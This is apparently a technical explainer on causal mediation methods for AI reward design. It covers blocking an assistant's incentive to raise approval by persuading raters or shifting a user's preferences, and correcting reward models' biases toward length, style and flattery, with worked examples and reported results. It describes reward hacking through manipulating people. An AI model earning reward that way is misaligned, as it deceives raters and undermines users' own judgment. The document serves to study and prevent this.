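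The formal condition behind the last two is that R(a, m) is independent of M(ā) given w. This condition links counterfactuals from two different worlds, so no experiment can test it directly. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, obtain it by assuming a model in which the noise terms of different variables are independent. The data must also contain every combination of answer and mediator that the formula uses.

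Suppose a persuasive answer raises the chance that a rater believes a claim from 0.5 to 0.9. Raters approve of the two answers at these rates:

| Answer | Chance of belief | Approval without belief | Approval with belief | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Persuasive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

The total effect of persuasion is +0.06, so training on raw approval favours the persuasive answer. If the persuasive answer convinced only the same share of raters as the plain answer, its approval would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, and the effect through belief is 0.46 − 0.30 = +0.16. Raters like the persuasive answer less at either level of belief, and its overall approval is higher only because it convinces more of them.

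For a mediator with two values, the indirect effect is the product of two differences. Here, belief raises approval by 0.4 and persuasion raises belief by 0.4, which gives 0.16 again. *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis* (Herlau and Larsen, 2022) uses this product to train agents, but maximises the indirect effect instead of blocking it. The agent in the paper has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A large indirect effect identifies a variable, such as whether the door is open, that the agent can control and that matters for success.

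The sign of the direct effect can depend on the second assumption. Suppose half the raters are trusting and half are sceptical, and belief has no influence on approval. Trusting raters believe every answer, and they approve of 60% of plain answers and 82% of persuasive ones. Sceptics believe no plain answers and 80% of persuasive ones, and they approve of 20% of plain answers and 10% of persuasive ones. These raters would produce exactly the figures in the table, even in a trial that assigned the answers at random. But the true direct effect would be +0.06, because none of the effect passes through belief. To rule this out, a developer would have to measure how trusting the raters are, or run a second experiment that sets their beliefs, for example by telling some of them independently whether the claim is true.

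### When one variable feeds both kinds of path

The third assumption fails if persuasive answers make raters less likely to check a claim and checking affects both what they believe and whether they approve. Checking then lies on two paths to approval. The developer wants to keep the path that runs directly from checking to approval and block the one that runs through belief.

Avin and colleagues turn this into a general test. A path-specific effect is not identifiable from experiments if some variable W, other than the cause itself, meets three conditions:

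1. A kept path runs from the cause to W.
2. A kept path runs from W to the outcome.
3. A blocked path also runs from W to the outcome.

A variable W is called a recanting witness when it has to behave as if the cause had one value along one path and another value along the other. If no such variable exists and no hidden factor influences more than one variable in the graph, the path-specific effect is identifiable from experiments.

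Their medical example concerns AZT, an early AIDS drug. AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading doctors to prescribe antibiotics. Nobody can identify the effect of AZT with only the path through antibiotics blocked, because calculating it requires knowing how often the same patient would have pneumonia with the drug but not without it. AZT can also cause headaches, but in their graph headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the effect with that path blocked can be identified.

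The two models of checking agree on every experiment but give different direct effects of persuasion. Suppose raters come to believe an answer if and only if they check it. They approve if they check or believe, and otherwise approve half the time. Now suppose everyone gets the persuasive answer, but belief is held at its value under the plain one. In the first model, every rater would check at least one of the two answers, so all of them approve. In the second model, type 3 never checks, so approval is 5/6. Plain answers get 5/6 approval in both models, so the direct effect of persuasion is +1/6 in the first and 0 in the second.

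A path-specific objective runs into this problem after one time step. In the first step, the objective blocks the arrow from the assistant's action to the next delicate state, Z₁, but keeps the arrow to the next robust state, S₁. No variable other than the action feeds both a kept and a blocked path, so the effect on the first reward is identifiable. By the second step, S₁ affects the reward along kept paths but also affects Z₂ through an arrow the objective blocks. For Alice, S₁ might be what she eats this week, which changes how satisfied she is and what she will want next week. Scoring the second week requires knowing both what she would eat after the assistant's real reply and what she would have eaten after the default one.

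Farquhar and colleagues cite the test for this purpose but appear to state it backwards, calling an effect unidentifiable when no such variable exists. They still apply the test in its original form, naming S₁ as the variable that prevents identification.

Avin and colleagues also show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause. A developer could therefore get an identifiable effect by blocking only the arrow from the assistant's reply to Alice's preferences, but the assistant could still gain by changing her preferences through her diet. Linear models are an exception to the test. If the outcome is a weighted sum of its inputs, its average depends only on the average of each input, so it does not matter which values occur together in the same person.

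### Assumptions that fill the gap

A simulator can compute any nested counterfactual, but it requires every equation in the model, including how noise enters it. A learned reward model is a program, so a developer can rerun it in this way, even down to individual neurons, but can't do the same with the person reading the answer. A simulator of people could match the results of every experiment and still be based on the wrong one of the two checking models.

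Another option is to assume that a person's responses in the two worlds are independent. In the checking example, a third of raters would not check after a plain answer and two-thirds would not check after a persuasive one. Independence implies that 2/9 would check after neither, which makes the direct effect +1/18. This assumption requires no new data but is hard to believe about people, since someone who checks one answer is probably more likely to check another. Farquhar and colleagues suggest assuming independence in simulated environments, where the designer can make it true.

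They also mention bounds, which require weaker assumptions. The share of raters who check after neither answer must be between 0 and 1/3, because only a third do not check after a plain answer. The direct effect must therefore lie between 0 and +1/6, the values in the two models, so persuasion does not directly lower approval here. More generally, a developer can rank two actions if the lowest possible score of one exceeds the highest possible score of the other.

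*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids quantities that span two worlds by treating the cause as having separate parts. In Nabi and colleagues' example, smoking exposes people to both nicotine and smoke, while a nicotine patch supplies only the nicotine. Similarly, a developer could show raters an answer that combines the content of the persuasive answer with the tone of the plain one. If tone affects approval only through belief, and content does not affect belief, this experiment measures the direct effect. The paper proves that the new definition and the nested one remain closely linked except when there is a recanting witness, so in the multi-step case the experiment may measure a different effect.

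### Counterfactuals that lose their tie to the history

Some methods estimate what would have happened to a particular person under other actions. Everitt and colleagues' counterfactual reward functions, for instance, use a real history to infer what the user wants and then replay the interaction under a safe policy. The model must describe the noise behind each real event to carry information from a real history into an imagined one.

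A popular choice for systems with a finite number of states is the Gumbel-max model. It attaches a random number G_s to every possible next state s, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel. The next state is the one with the largest value of

log P(s | current state, action) + G_s.

To use an observed transition, the analyst draws many sets of these random numbers and discards those that would not have produced it. The analyst then uses the remaining sets to simulate what might have followed a different action. If a patient's blood sugar rose after insulin, which is unusual, the remaining sets make a rise more likely under the different action too. Other ways of adding noise fit the same transition probabilities but give different counterfactuals, so data on transitions do not identify the counterfactual.

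Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, found a further problem. The observation is informative only about states that could have followed the real state and action. If none of those states can follow the imagined state and action, the counterfactual probabilities equal the ordinary ones. The result is then a forecast for any patient in the imagined state, even though it still looks specific to this patient. This becomes more likely the longer the two histories run, because they can diverge further.

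Their remedy is to allow only imagined histories that come back under the influence of the real one within k steps. An algorithm removes the actions that break this rule, and then finds the best remaining policy. It needs the true transition probabilities. Kazemi and colleagues tested it on three simulations:

- In a 4 × 4 grid, the observed agent fell into a dangerous square on its third step. The method found no improvement for k up to 6, and a route to the goal from k = 7.
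- In an epidemic with one infected person, the observed policy did nothing for seven steps. With k = 8, which removes the restriction, the best policy vaccinated that person at once and ended the epidemic. This is sensible advice, but it owes nothing to the course of the observed epidemic.
- In a model of sepsis, k = 3 was enough to find the best policy for a patient who had neither died nor gone home after ten steps. Improving on a catastrophic course required a much looser restriction.

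A counterfactual reward function that lost its link to the real user would score the system by a typical user's feedback instead. A lasting trait, such as the user's intention, can preserve this link, whereas the Gumbel-max model draws new noise at each step. The path-specific objective is less vulnerable to this problem because it starts from the current state at each decision and simulates only the future.

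### Learning a path-specific policy from records

Nabi and colleagues developed methods that use medical records to choose treatments when only some of a treatment's effects should count. They applied these methods to HIV drugs, which act on the virus chemically, but toxic drugs also lead patients to skip doses. They wanted to find the treatment policy that would have the best chemical effect if toxicity and adherence stayed as they would be under a reference drug.

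One method adapts Q-learning to this goal. It works backwards from the last decision, estimating the value of each treatment given the patient's history. To make the records resemble a world with reference-drug adherence, it multiplies each patient's contribution by

P(mediator | reference treatment, history) / P(mediator | actual treatment, history).

In the persuasion example, raters who believed the persuasive answer get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and those who did not get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average approval is 0.30, as before. This estimate can be noisy in small samples because a large share of it comes from the 10% of raters who were not persuaded.

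The method needs records of histories, treatments, mediators and outcomes, with no unmeasured confounding of the treatments or mediators. It also needs correct models of the mediator and of the value of treatment at every stage. It handles several time steps, although Farquhar and colleagues describe it as limited to one. It avoids the recanting witness problem because it blocks only the arrows from treatments to mediators. If the first drug improves a patient's health, and better health makes the patient more careful about taking pills, the method still counts the resulting change in adherence. The equivalent objective for Alice's assistant would leave open the path through her diet to her preferences.

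The researchers applied four methods to records of more than 50,000 HIV patients in Nigeria. The outcome was the logarithm of the CD4 count, a measure of immune function (higher is better). The first two methods covered two treatment decisions over a year, and the other two covered only the first decision. The table gives predicted averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Under the treatments actually given | Path-specific policy | Policy for the overall effect |
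|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging fitted models into the formula | 5.64 | 6.89 (5.76–7.10) | 6.79 (5.68–6.90) |
| Q-learning | 5.64 | 7.34 (6.10–7.55) | 6.89 (5.82–7.12) |
| Searching over simple rules | 5.54 | 5.58 (5.54–5.62) | 5.56 (5.55–5.58) |
| Modelling treatment differences directly | 5.54 | 5.62 (5.50–5.67) | 5.79 (5.59–6.04) |

The path-specific policy scored higher in three of the four comparisons, but the intervals overlap in all of them, and no trial tested the policies on patients. The path-specific figures also apply to patients whose toxicity and adherence stay at reference levels, and prescribing the recommended drug would not keep them there. The Q-learning figure of 7.34 looks too high. If the logarithms are natural, it corresponds to about 1,540 cells per cubic millimetre, above the normal range of 500 to 1,500 that Nabi and colleagues give.

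The search over simple rules was the best protected against modelling errors. Its estimator uses models of treatment choice, the mediator and the outcome, and converges on the right answer if any two of them are correct.

### Effects that arrive later

A system that talks to someone every day can influence tomorrow's reward as well as today's. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023) divide the effect of a policy into four parts: an immediate and a delayed direct effect, and an immediate and a delayed effect through the mediator. They draw the mediator at random from its distribution among people in the same state under the other policy, rather than using the value a particular person would have had. This avoids having to combine what would happen to the same person under two different policies.

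Their estimators need many sequences of states, actions, mediators and rewards. They also require that there is no unmeasured confounding, that each relevant action occurs often enough in every state, and that the next state and reward depend on the past only through the current state, action and mediator. Using them involves modeling how the data-collecting policy chose actions, how the mediator and reward respond, how often each state occurs in the long run, and what each action is worth over time. The estimates of immediate effects are consistent if any one of three sets of these models is correct, and the estimates of delayed effects are consistent if either of two sets is correct.

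Ge and colleagues confirmed this in simulations by corrupting some of the models. They also compared their estimators of the immediate effects with older ones that treat observations as independent. The older estimators worked when actions did not influence later states but were biased when they did.

The real data came from a six-month study of 1,565 medical interns, who received a phone notification on a random 75% of days. Some notifications encouraged them to rest or reported on their recent activity. The reward was the intern's mood score, the mediators were step count and hours of sleep, and the state was the previous mood score.

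| Policy, compared with no notifications | Immediate direct | Immediate mediated | Delayed direct | Delayed mediated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random notifications | −0.007 | −0.000 | −0.085 | −0.008 | −0.100 |
| Notifications chosen by previous mood | 0.018 | −0.001 | 0.077 | −0.005 | 0.090 |

Random notifications had a total effect of −0.100 (standard error 0.041), but an analysis of immediate effects alone would have found almost no harm. The second policy looks better, but Ge and colleagues chose and evaluated it on the same data, so its estimated benefit may be too high.

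A developer could use such estimates to check whether an assistant earns its ratings through a delicate mediator. The estimates would not fully isolate that influence, because the delayed direct effect includes changes that reach later mediators through the state. The method also handles only a limited set of discrete actions, such as sending or not sending a notification, whereas a chatbot has a vast number of possible replies.

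### Wrong estimates and surviving incentives

A poor estimate of the natural distribution can cause the wrong action to be rewarded, even when it gives the system no incentive to control the delicate state. Suppose approval of the persuasive answer among believers is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and only 20% of raters would believe the claim under the default, but the developer estimates 50%.

| Share of believers used in the score | Plain answer | Persuasive answer |
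|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 50% (developer's estimate) | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Changing beliefs doesn't raise the system's score, because the score uses 50% whatever the system does. But the system gives the persuasive answer, which convinces 90% of raters as a side effect.

Reweighting real ratings can fail in a worse way, because those ratings already contain the system's influence and the weights have to remove it. If the developer's model estimates that persuasive answers convince 70% of raters when they really convince 90%, believers get a weight of 0.5/0.7 and non-believers 0.5/0.3. Believers then make up 79% of the weighted raters of persuasive answers, instead of the intended 50%. With the original approval rates, the persuasive answer scores 0.42 and the plain one 0.40, so the system is again earning reward by changing beliefs. A developer can catch this particular error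 by checking whether the weighted share of believers is the same for both answers.

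## Holding a surface feature fixed when a reward model scores

A developer can rerun a frozen reward model many times, but changing only the length of a real answer is difficult because any rewrite also changes the wording. Some developers instead use many scored responses to estimate how much length contributes to the score, then subtract that amount. Others edit the values inside the reward model that encode length or style. Most of these corrections leave the reward model's parameters unchanged.

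### Subtracting what length predicts

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which replaces the score r(x) of a response x with r(x) − α|x|, where |x| is the number of characters. A common choice is α = 0.001, which subtracts one point for every 1,000 characters. The penalty assumes that each extra character adds the same amount to the score, regardless of the response's content or length, and that the developer knows this amount. Reward models use different scales, so a one-point gap can be large for one model and trivial for another. A model that already scores responses lower for being long needs a negative α.

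Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the contribution of length from data. They assume that the score is a sum, r(x) = r*(x) + b(|x|), where r* is the score they want and b depends only on length. They take a large batch of scored responses, fit a curve r̂ that gives the expected score at each length, and correct the difference between two responses to

r(x₁) − r(x₂) − [r̂(|x₁|) − r̂(|x₂|)].

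They fit the curve by locally weighted regression. To find the curve's value at a given length, they fit a straight line to a chosen fraction of the responses, those closest in length, giving the closest ones the most weight. They then repeat the fit with less weight on responses whose scores are far from the curve, so that a few outliers don't distort it. Correcting 300,000 scores this way took 30 seconds on a single processor.

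The method assumes that there are enough responses near every length and that the bias changes slowly with length. It also makes the much stronger assumption that the average true quality of responses is the same at every length.

The running example, in which r = q + 0.8m + 0.3qm for quality q and length m, shows what happens otherwise. Let q̄(m) be the average quality of responses of length m. Subtracting the average score at each length leaves

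(q − q̄(m))(1 + 0.3m),

so the correction grades each response against others of the same length. If average quality is 1.5 at every length, response A (q = 1, m = 3) gets −0.95 and response B (q = 2, m = 1) gets 0.65, and the better answer wins. Now suppose that longer answers really are better on average, with a mean quality of 1 at length 1 and 2 at length 3. A response with quality 2 and length 3 gets 0, while one with quality 1.5 and length 1 gets 0.65. The correction has reversed the right order, even though the first response would score higher at any shared length.

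Fitting one curve to responses from many prompts adds another source of error, because the general level of each prompt's scores is arbitrary. If prompts that call for long answers happen to have a high level, that difference appears in the curve as an effect of length. Fein and colleagues similarly point out that a correction that removes the overall link between length and reward may not work when a developer has to choose among several answers to one prompt.

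Huang and colleagues tested both corrections on 33 reward models using RewardBench, a benchmark in which the model picks the better of two responses. Before correction, the average strength of the rank correlation between length and score was 0.29. The penalty reduced it only to 0.21, partly because it made some models score short responses higher, while regression reduced it to 0.02. The drop to 0.02 is weak evidence that the models became better at judging responses, because regression removes the correlation by construction. Accuracy is a better test, and it rose by an average of 3.11 points when the researchers applied the penalty and then the regression.

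They also measured how much a language model's win rate varied when they told it to be concise or detailed. With Eurus-RM-7b as the judge, this variation was 37.8% under the length penalty and 11.8% under regression. The standard value of α had little effect on that reward model because of its scale.

### Editing the neurons that track style

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) present CIRM, a method that edits neurons inside the reward model (the individual values a network computes on the way to its output). CIRM targets five features of a response: its number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers, and the share of its words that also appear in the question.

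1. Run 500 examples from RewardBench through the reward model and record each neuron's activation after the last piece of text.
2. For each feature, calculate the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and the amount of that feature in the response. Select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest.
3. Search for a good combination of values of k, from 50 to 5,000 for each feature, using the same examples.
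4. Record the median activation of every selected neuron.
5. When scoring a new response, replace the selected activations with these medians and let the rest of the network run as usual.

The selected neurons act as the mediator. If m(x) is their activation for response x, the ordinary comparison r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂)) is a total effect. CIRM instead computes

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*),

where m* is the set of medians. This is a controlled direct effect, because both responses get the same fixed values.

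Shinoda and colleagues applied CIRM to two small reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version got right. The first two columns split RewardBench by whether the preferred answer was longer or shorter. In RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, the better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy part and the plainer style in the Hard part.

| Reward model and correction | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall |
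|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 95.14 | 77.93 | 88.43 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 82.39 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| FsfairX, regression | 93.45 | 85.95 | 59.64 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 95.25 | 78.02 | 88.95 | 49.04 | 71.24 |
| GRM, uncorrected | 89.94 | 89.34 | 86.68 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
| GRM, length penalty | 88.14 | 90.99 | 84.00 | 51.25 | 68.94 |
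| GRM, regression | 90.62 | 88.35 | 69.52 | 66.96 | 68.89 |
| GRM, CIRM | 90.17 | 89.42 | 86.18 | 47.59 | 68.55 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids a trade-off seen with regression. Regression improved FsfairX's accuracy by 8 points where the preferred answer was shorter, but cut it from 88.43 to 59.64 on RM-Bench Easy. CIRM caused no such loss, but it barely helped FsfairX where the preferred answer was shorter. Accuracy there rose from 77.93 to 78.02, or about one more correct choice in 1,200.

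A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on the Easy and Hard parts. FsfairX starts with a gap of 39 points in favour of elaborate answers, and CIRM leaves a gap of 40. Regression overcorrects, to 20 points in favour of plain answers. The length penalty leaves a gap of 23 points and has the best overall accuracy. For GRM, regression almost closes the gap, while CIRM reduces it only from 41 points to 39. CIRM edited about 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7%) but only 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%), which may explain why it changed FsfairX so little.

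CIRM selects neurons by correlation, so a neuron that tracks length may also carry information about whether an answer is complete, and holding it fixed removes both. Neurons that CIRM doesn't select may still carry information about length. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that CIRM may work less well when a bias is spread widely through the network.

### Why medians worked better than the other response's values

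Shinoda and colleagues also tried setting the selected activations to zero, and replacing those of the first response with those of the second. This replacement corresponds to a natural direct effect. Using medians gave the best results on the reward-model benchmarks.

Using medians also gives every response its own score, r(x, m*), so a developer can rank any number of responses or use the score in reinforcement learning. The natural direct effect is defined only for a pair, and its sign can depend on which response serves as the reference. In the version of the running example with an interaction of −0.6, A scores 0.4 lower than B when both are scored at B's length, but 0.8 higher when both are scored at A's length. A method that always used the reference response's length could rank either answer first, depending on the order in which the developer entered them.

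Using medians may itself affect the score, though. Each median is a typical value for one neuron, but there may be no real response that produces all of them together. The later parts of the network would then receive a combination that did not occur in training, and they may not process it as they would a response of ordinary length and style.

### Effects on the language models trained with corrected scores

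Shinoda and colleagues next used the corrected reward models to label training data. A language model had produced five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected responses. They then trained the language model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to favour the preferred responses without a separate reinforcement-learning stage.

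They evaluated the results mainly with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline's. This judge also tends to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) therefore introduced a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

The length-controlled win rate is an estimated counterfactual. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that the estimate can be inaccurate when the data lack answers of the lengths it requires, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%.

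The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta.

| Reward model and correction | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 37.78 | 49.74 | 2,368 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 44.03 | 46.88 | 1,881 |
| FsfairX, regression | 43.11 | 47.07 | 1,929 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 39.49 | 51.19 | 2,345 |
| GRM, uncorrected | 37.53 | 47.47 | 2,193 |
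| GRM, length penalty | 44.49 | 40.18 | 1,571 |
| GRM, regression | 39.77 | 47.59 | 2,119 |
| GRM, CIRM | 41.89 | 50.13 | 2,201 |

CIRM raised both win rates here, and again with FsfairX when the researchers trained Google's Gemma-2-9B. With GRM and Gemma, the length-controlled rate rose slightly, from 58.77 to 59.19, but the raw rate fell from 57.24 to 56.62. In all four settings, the length penalty gave the highest length-controlled rate but lowered the raw rate. A developer who cares about the length-controlled rate would choose the penalty, while one who trusts the judge's raw preferences would usually choose CIRM.

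Shinoda and colleagues point out that Llama did about as well with CIRM's labels as with labels from INF, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. INF's labels gave win rates of 40.63 and 49.61. However, the uncorrected FsfairX already gave a raw win rate of 49.74, which means that much of that result does not depend on the correction.

It is also unclear whether less bias explains the gains with FsfairX. It preferred the longer response in 63.19% of its labels before the correction and 63.35% afterwards. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, and the improvements of 1.7 and 1.5 points for Llama could be noise. The evidence from GRM is stronger, since its gains were larger and it preferred the longer response less often after the correction (51.71% of labels, down from 54.85%).

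Regression did better in Huang and colleagues' DPO experiments, where it raised Llama's length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points. Shinoda and colleagues found a gain of 5.3 points with FsfairX, one of the two reward models Huang and colleagues used.

### Removing a direction from the final layer

Fein and colleagues use one edit at the end of the network in place of many near the beginning. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the response as a long vector h. The researchers collect these vectors for pairs of correct answers to the same mathematics question, one verbose and one concise. They subtract the average concise vector from the average verbose one and scale the result to length one, which gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then remove each new response's component along p:

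h_null = h − (p·h)p.

The reward model computes its score from h_null. Where its last step is a single linear layer with weights w, the corrected score is

w·h − (w·p)(p·h).

This is a linear length penalty, but it uses the model's internal measure of verbosity. The model's own weights determine the penalty's size and sign, so a developer does not need to know in advance whether the model favours or penalises verbosity. Suppose a verbose answer has p·h = 4 and a concise one has p·h = 1. If w·p = 0.5, the model favours verbosity, and the correction subtracts 2 points from the verbose answer and 0.5 from the concise one. If w·p = −0.5, the model penalises verbosity, and the correction adds the same amounts.

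Under this formula, setting the component along p to a different constant would add the same amount to every response's score, so the choice of fixed value does not affect comparisons. The choice mattered for CIRM because CIRM edits mostly early neurons, and the later layers respond to them nonlinearly.

In Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, the correction narrowed the gap between concise and padded answers, whichever way a model was biased. On RewardBench2, a successor to RewardBench, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa model. It rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that scored padded answers lower. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues do not consider this a significant degradation, but their test allowed for a loss of up to 5 points.

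They also had the reward models choose among 64 answers to each mathematics question in a set not used to find the direction. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For the open-ended prompts of AlpacaEval, they fitted a new direction to a separate set of 293 prompts. The length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five models, and the method did better than Huang and colleagues' regression. A developer may therefore need a new direction for each kind of task.

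Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues measured how strongly each reward model's preference for low, medium or high expressed confidence correlated with whether the answer was correct. Removing the full confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half of each component left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B intact.

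The method did not work for flattery. Even on questions that the reward models could answer correctly, they agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. The same direction seems to represent both kinds of agreement.

### A counterfactual baseline for steps in mathematics

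Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer, and developers use them to choose among several attempts at a problem. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that these models gave steps higher scores when the researchers lengthened them without changing their meaning.

In their causal graph, a step determines both its length L and its logical correctness C, and both affect the reward model's prediction P. Other features N, such as fluency, also affect P. The effect they want to keep is

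P(C = c, N = n, L = ℓ) − P(C = c*, N = n*, L = ℓ).

The first term is the step's actual score. The second is the score that a step of the same length would get with its correctness removed. Nobody can observe this second score directly, so Zheng and colleagues train a second, smaller language model, the bias estimator, to help approximate it. With r(x) the process reward model's score between 0 and 1, b(x) the estimator's output and σ the logistic function, the corrected score is

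r(x)σ(b(x)) − γσ(b(x)) − αℓ(x).

Here γ sets the strength of the correction and αℓ(x) is an ordinary length penalty. The product r(x)σ(b(x)) stands for the actual score, and the two subtracted terms stand for the baseline.

In the full version, the researchers train both models together, fitting the product to labels marking each step as correct or incorrect. They also penalise any correlation between r and length, and reward a correlation between b and length. To stop the estimator from reading the content, they randomly shift the numbers that identify the words in its input, which garbles the wording but keeps the length. Without this noise, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 49.2% to 47.2%.

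Zheng and colleagues tested the method by having the reward model choose among 16 solutions that Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated for each problem. The last column gives the average length of the chosen solution across the two benchmarks.

| Correction | MATH500 accuracy | GSM-Plus accuracy | Average accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 71.0 | 57.9 | 440 |
| Length penalty | 44.8 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 398 |
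| CoLD without joint training | 48.0 | 72.1 | 60.1 | 315 |
| CoLD | 49.2 | 73.8 | 61.5 | 258 |

Locally weighted regression lowered accuracy to 39.0% on MATH500 and 69.6% on GSM-Plus. CoLD also raised MATH500 accuracy with stronger language models, from 85.2% to 90.4% with Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% with DeepSeek-v3.1.

The drop in length is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because eight of the 16 candidates for each problem were lengthened copies of the other eight. The researchers made these copies by repeating each step or having a language model rewrite it at greater length. A reward model could therefore shorten its choices considerably by picking originals over their copies. This is less likely to explain the accuracy gain, because a copy nearly always has the same answer as its original. The researchers checked 300 lengthened sentences and found that 95.3%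 kept their meaning.

### Does the subtraction estimate that counterfactual?

The formula is easier to examine in a rearranged form:

(r(x) − γ)σ(b(x)) − αℓ(x).

Zheng and colleagues found that γ = 1.1 generally worked well. With that value, the first term is always negative because r is below 1. If the bias estimator scores a longer version of a step as more verbose, raising σ(b) from 0.5 to 0.6, a step with r = 0.9 loses 0.02 and a step with r = 0.2 loses 0.09. The method therefore penalizes length more in steps the reward model already scores low. This may be useful for choosing solutions, but it does not hold length fixed.

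The correction can even have the opposite of its intended effect when γ = 0.7, the best value for one of the language models Zheng and colleagues tested. A step with r = 0.9 then gains 0.02 from the same rise in σ(b), so only the separate length penalty counts against the extra words. If the subtracted terms measured the score of a step with its correctness removed, the developer would not be free to choose γ. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of length's effect is a proxy.

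A more direct check would be to average the reward model's own scores for incorrect steps of each length and compare the resulting curve with the subtracted terms. The researchers could do this because their training data had hundreds of thousands of steps labelled as correct or incorrect. Incorrect steps can be observed, though they are not the same as steps without any correctness.

Even a perfect estimate of the stated quantity would leave some influence of length. In the running example, with quality in the role of correctness and a reference quality of zero, the subtraction gives

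r(q, m) − r(0, m) = q(1 + 0.3m).

The subtraction removes 0.8m but keeps the interaction. Response A scores 1.9 at its own length of 3 and would score 2.2 if padded to length 4. The subtraction compares each response with a baseline at that response's own length, not at a shared length.

### Averaging over features as if they were confounders

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) also corrects process reward models but uses a different graph. It treats length, style and stock phrases as confounders, or common causes of the reasoning and its score. In this account, these features shape how a system writes its steps, and annotators tend to give high ratings to steps that contain them. A reward model trained on those ratings learns to use them in scoring.

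The standard remedy for a measured confounder Z is backdoor adjustment, which averages the outcome over the values of Z in proportion to how common they are overall:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] P(z).

The ordinary prediction E[Y | x] instead weights these values by P(z | x), how common they are among steps like x.

To find the features, Song and colleagues train sparse autoencoders on the reward model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. They then compare steps that are wrong but score highly with all other steps. Features whose average activation differs strongly between the two groups become Z. For each new step, they set the selected features to a range of typical values, run the rest of the reward model each time, and average the scores, weighting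 each by how often its value occurs in the data.

The researchers tested two process reward models with three language models, keeping the four highest-scoring partial solutions at each stage. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. All 12 combinations improved, by 0.3 to 3.6 points. Editing the selected features lowered the scores of wrong but high-scoring steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed the others. Editing random features had almost no effect.

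These results show that the selected features contribute to the high scores the reward model mistakenly gives, but not that the features are stylistic or confound anything. A feature that detects a common algebraic error would also pass the test if the reward model had wrongly learned to reward that error. Removing its influence would still be worthwhile, but the causal story about annotators and style would not explain why.

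### Mediator, confounder or mere correlate

A small invented data set shows why the label matters. Half the responses are thorough and half superficial. The table gives their average scores.

| Response | Score if short | Score if long | Share that are long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| Superficial | 1 | 2 | 20% |

Thorough responses score 3.6 on average and superficial ones 1.2. The causal arrows among thoroughness T, length L and score R determine how much of this 2.4 difference should remain after correcting for length.

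| Role of length | Graph | Adjustment | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | T → L → R and T → R | Give thorough responses the lengths that superficial ones have | 1.2 |
| Confounder | T ← L → R and T → R | Give both kinds the overall mix of lengths, half short and half long | 1.5 |
| Correlate | T → F → R, F → L and T → R | None | 2.4 |

Length is a mediator if thorough writers need more words and the reward model gives longer responses higher scores. It would be a confounder if, for example, a word limit set in advance affected both the response's thoroughness and its score. In the last row, F is the number of useful facts. These facts make a response longer and raise its score, but length itself has no effect on the score, so any correction for length would remove credit the response had earned for its facts.

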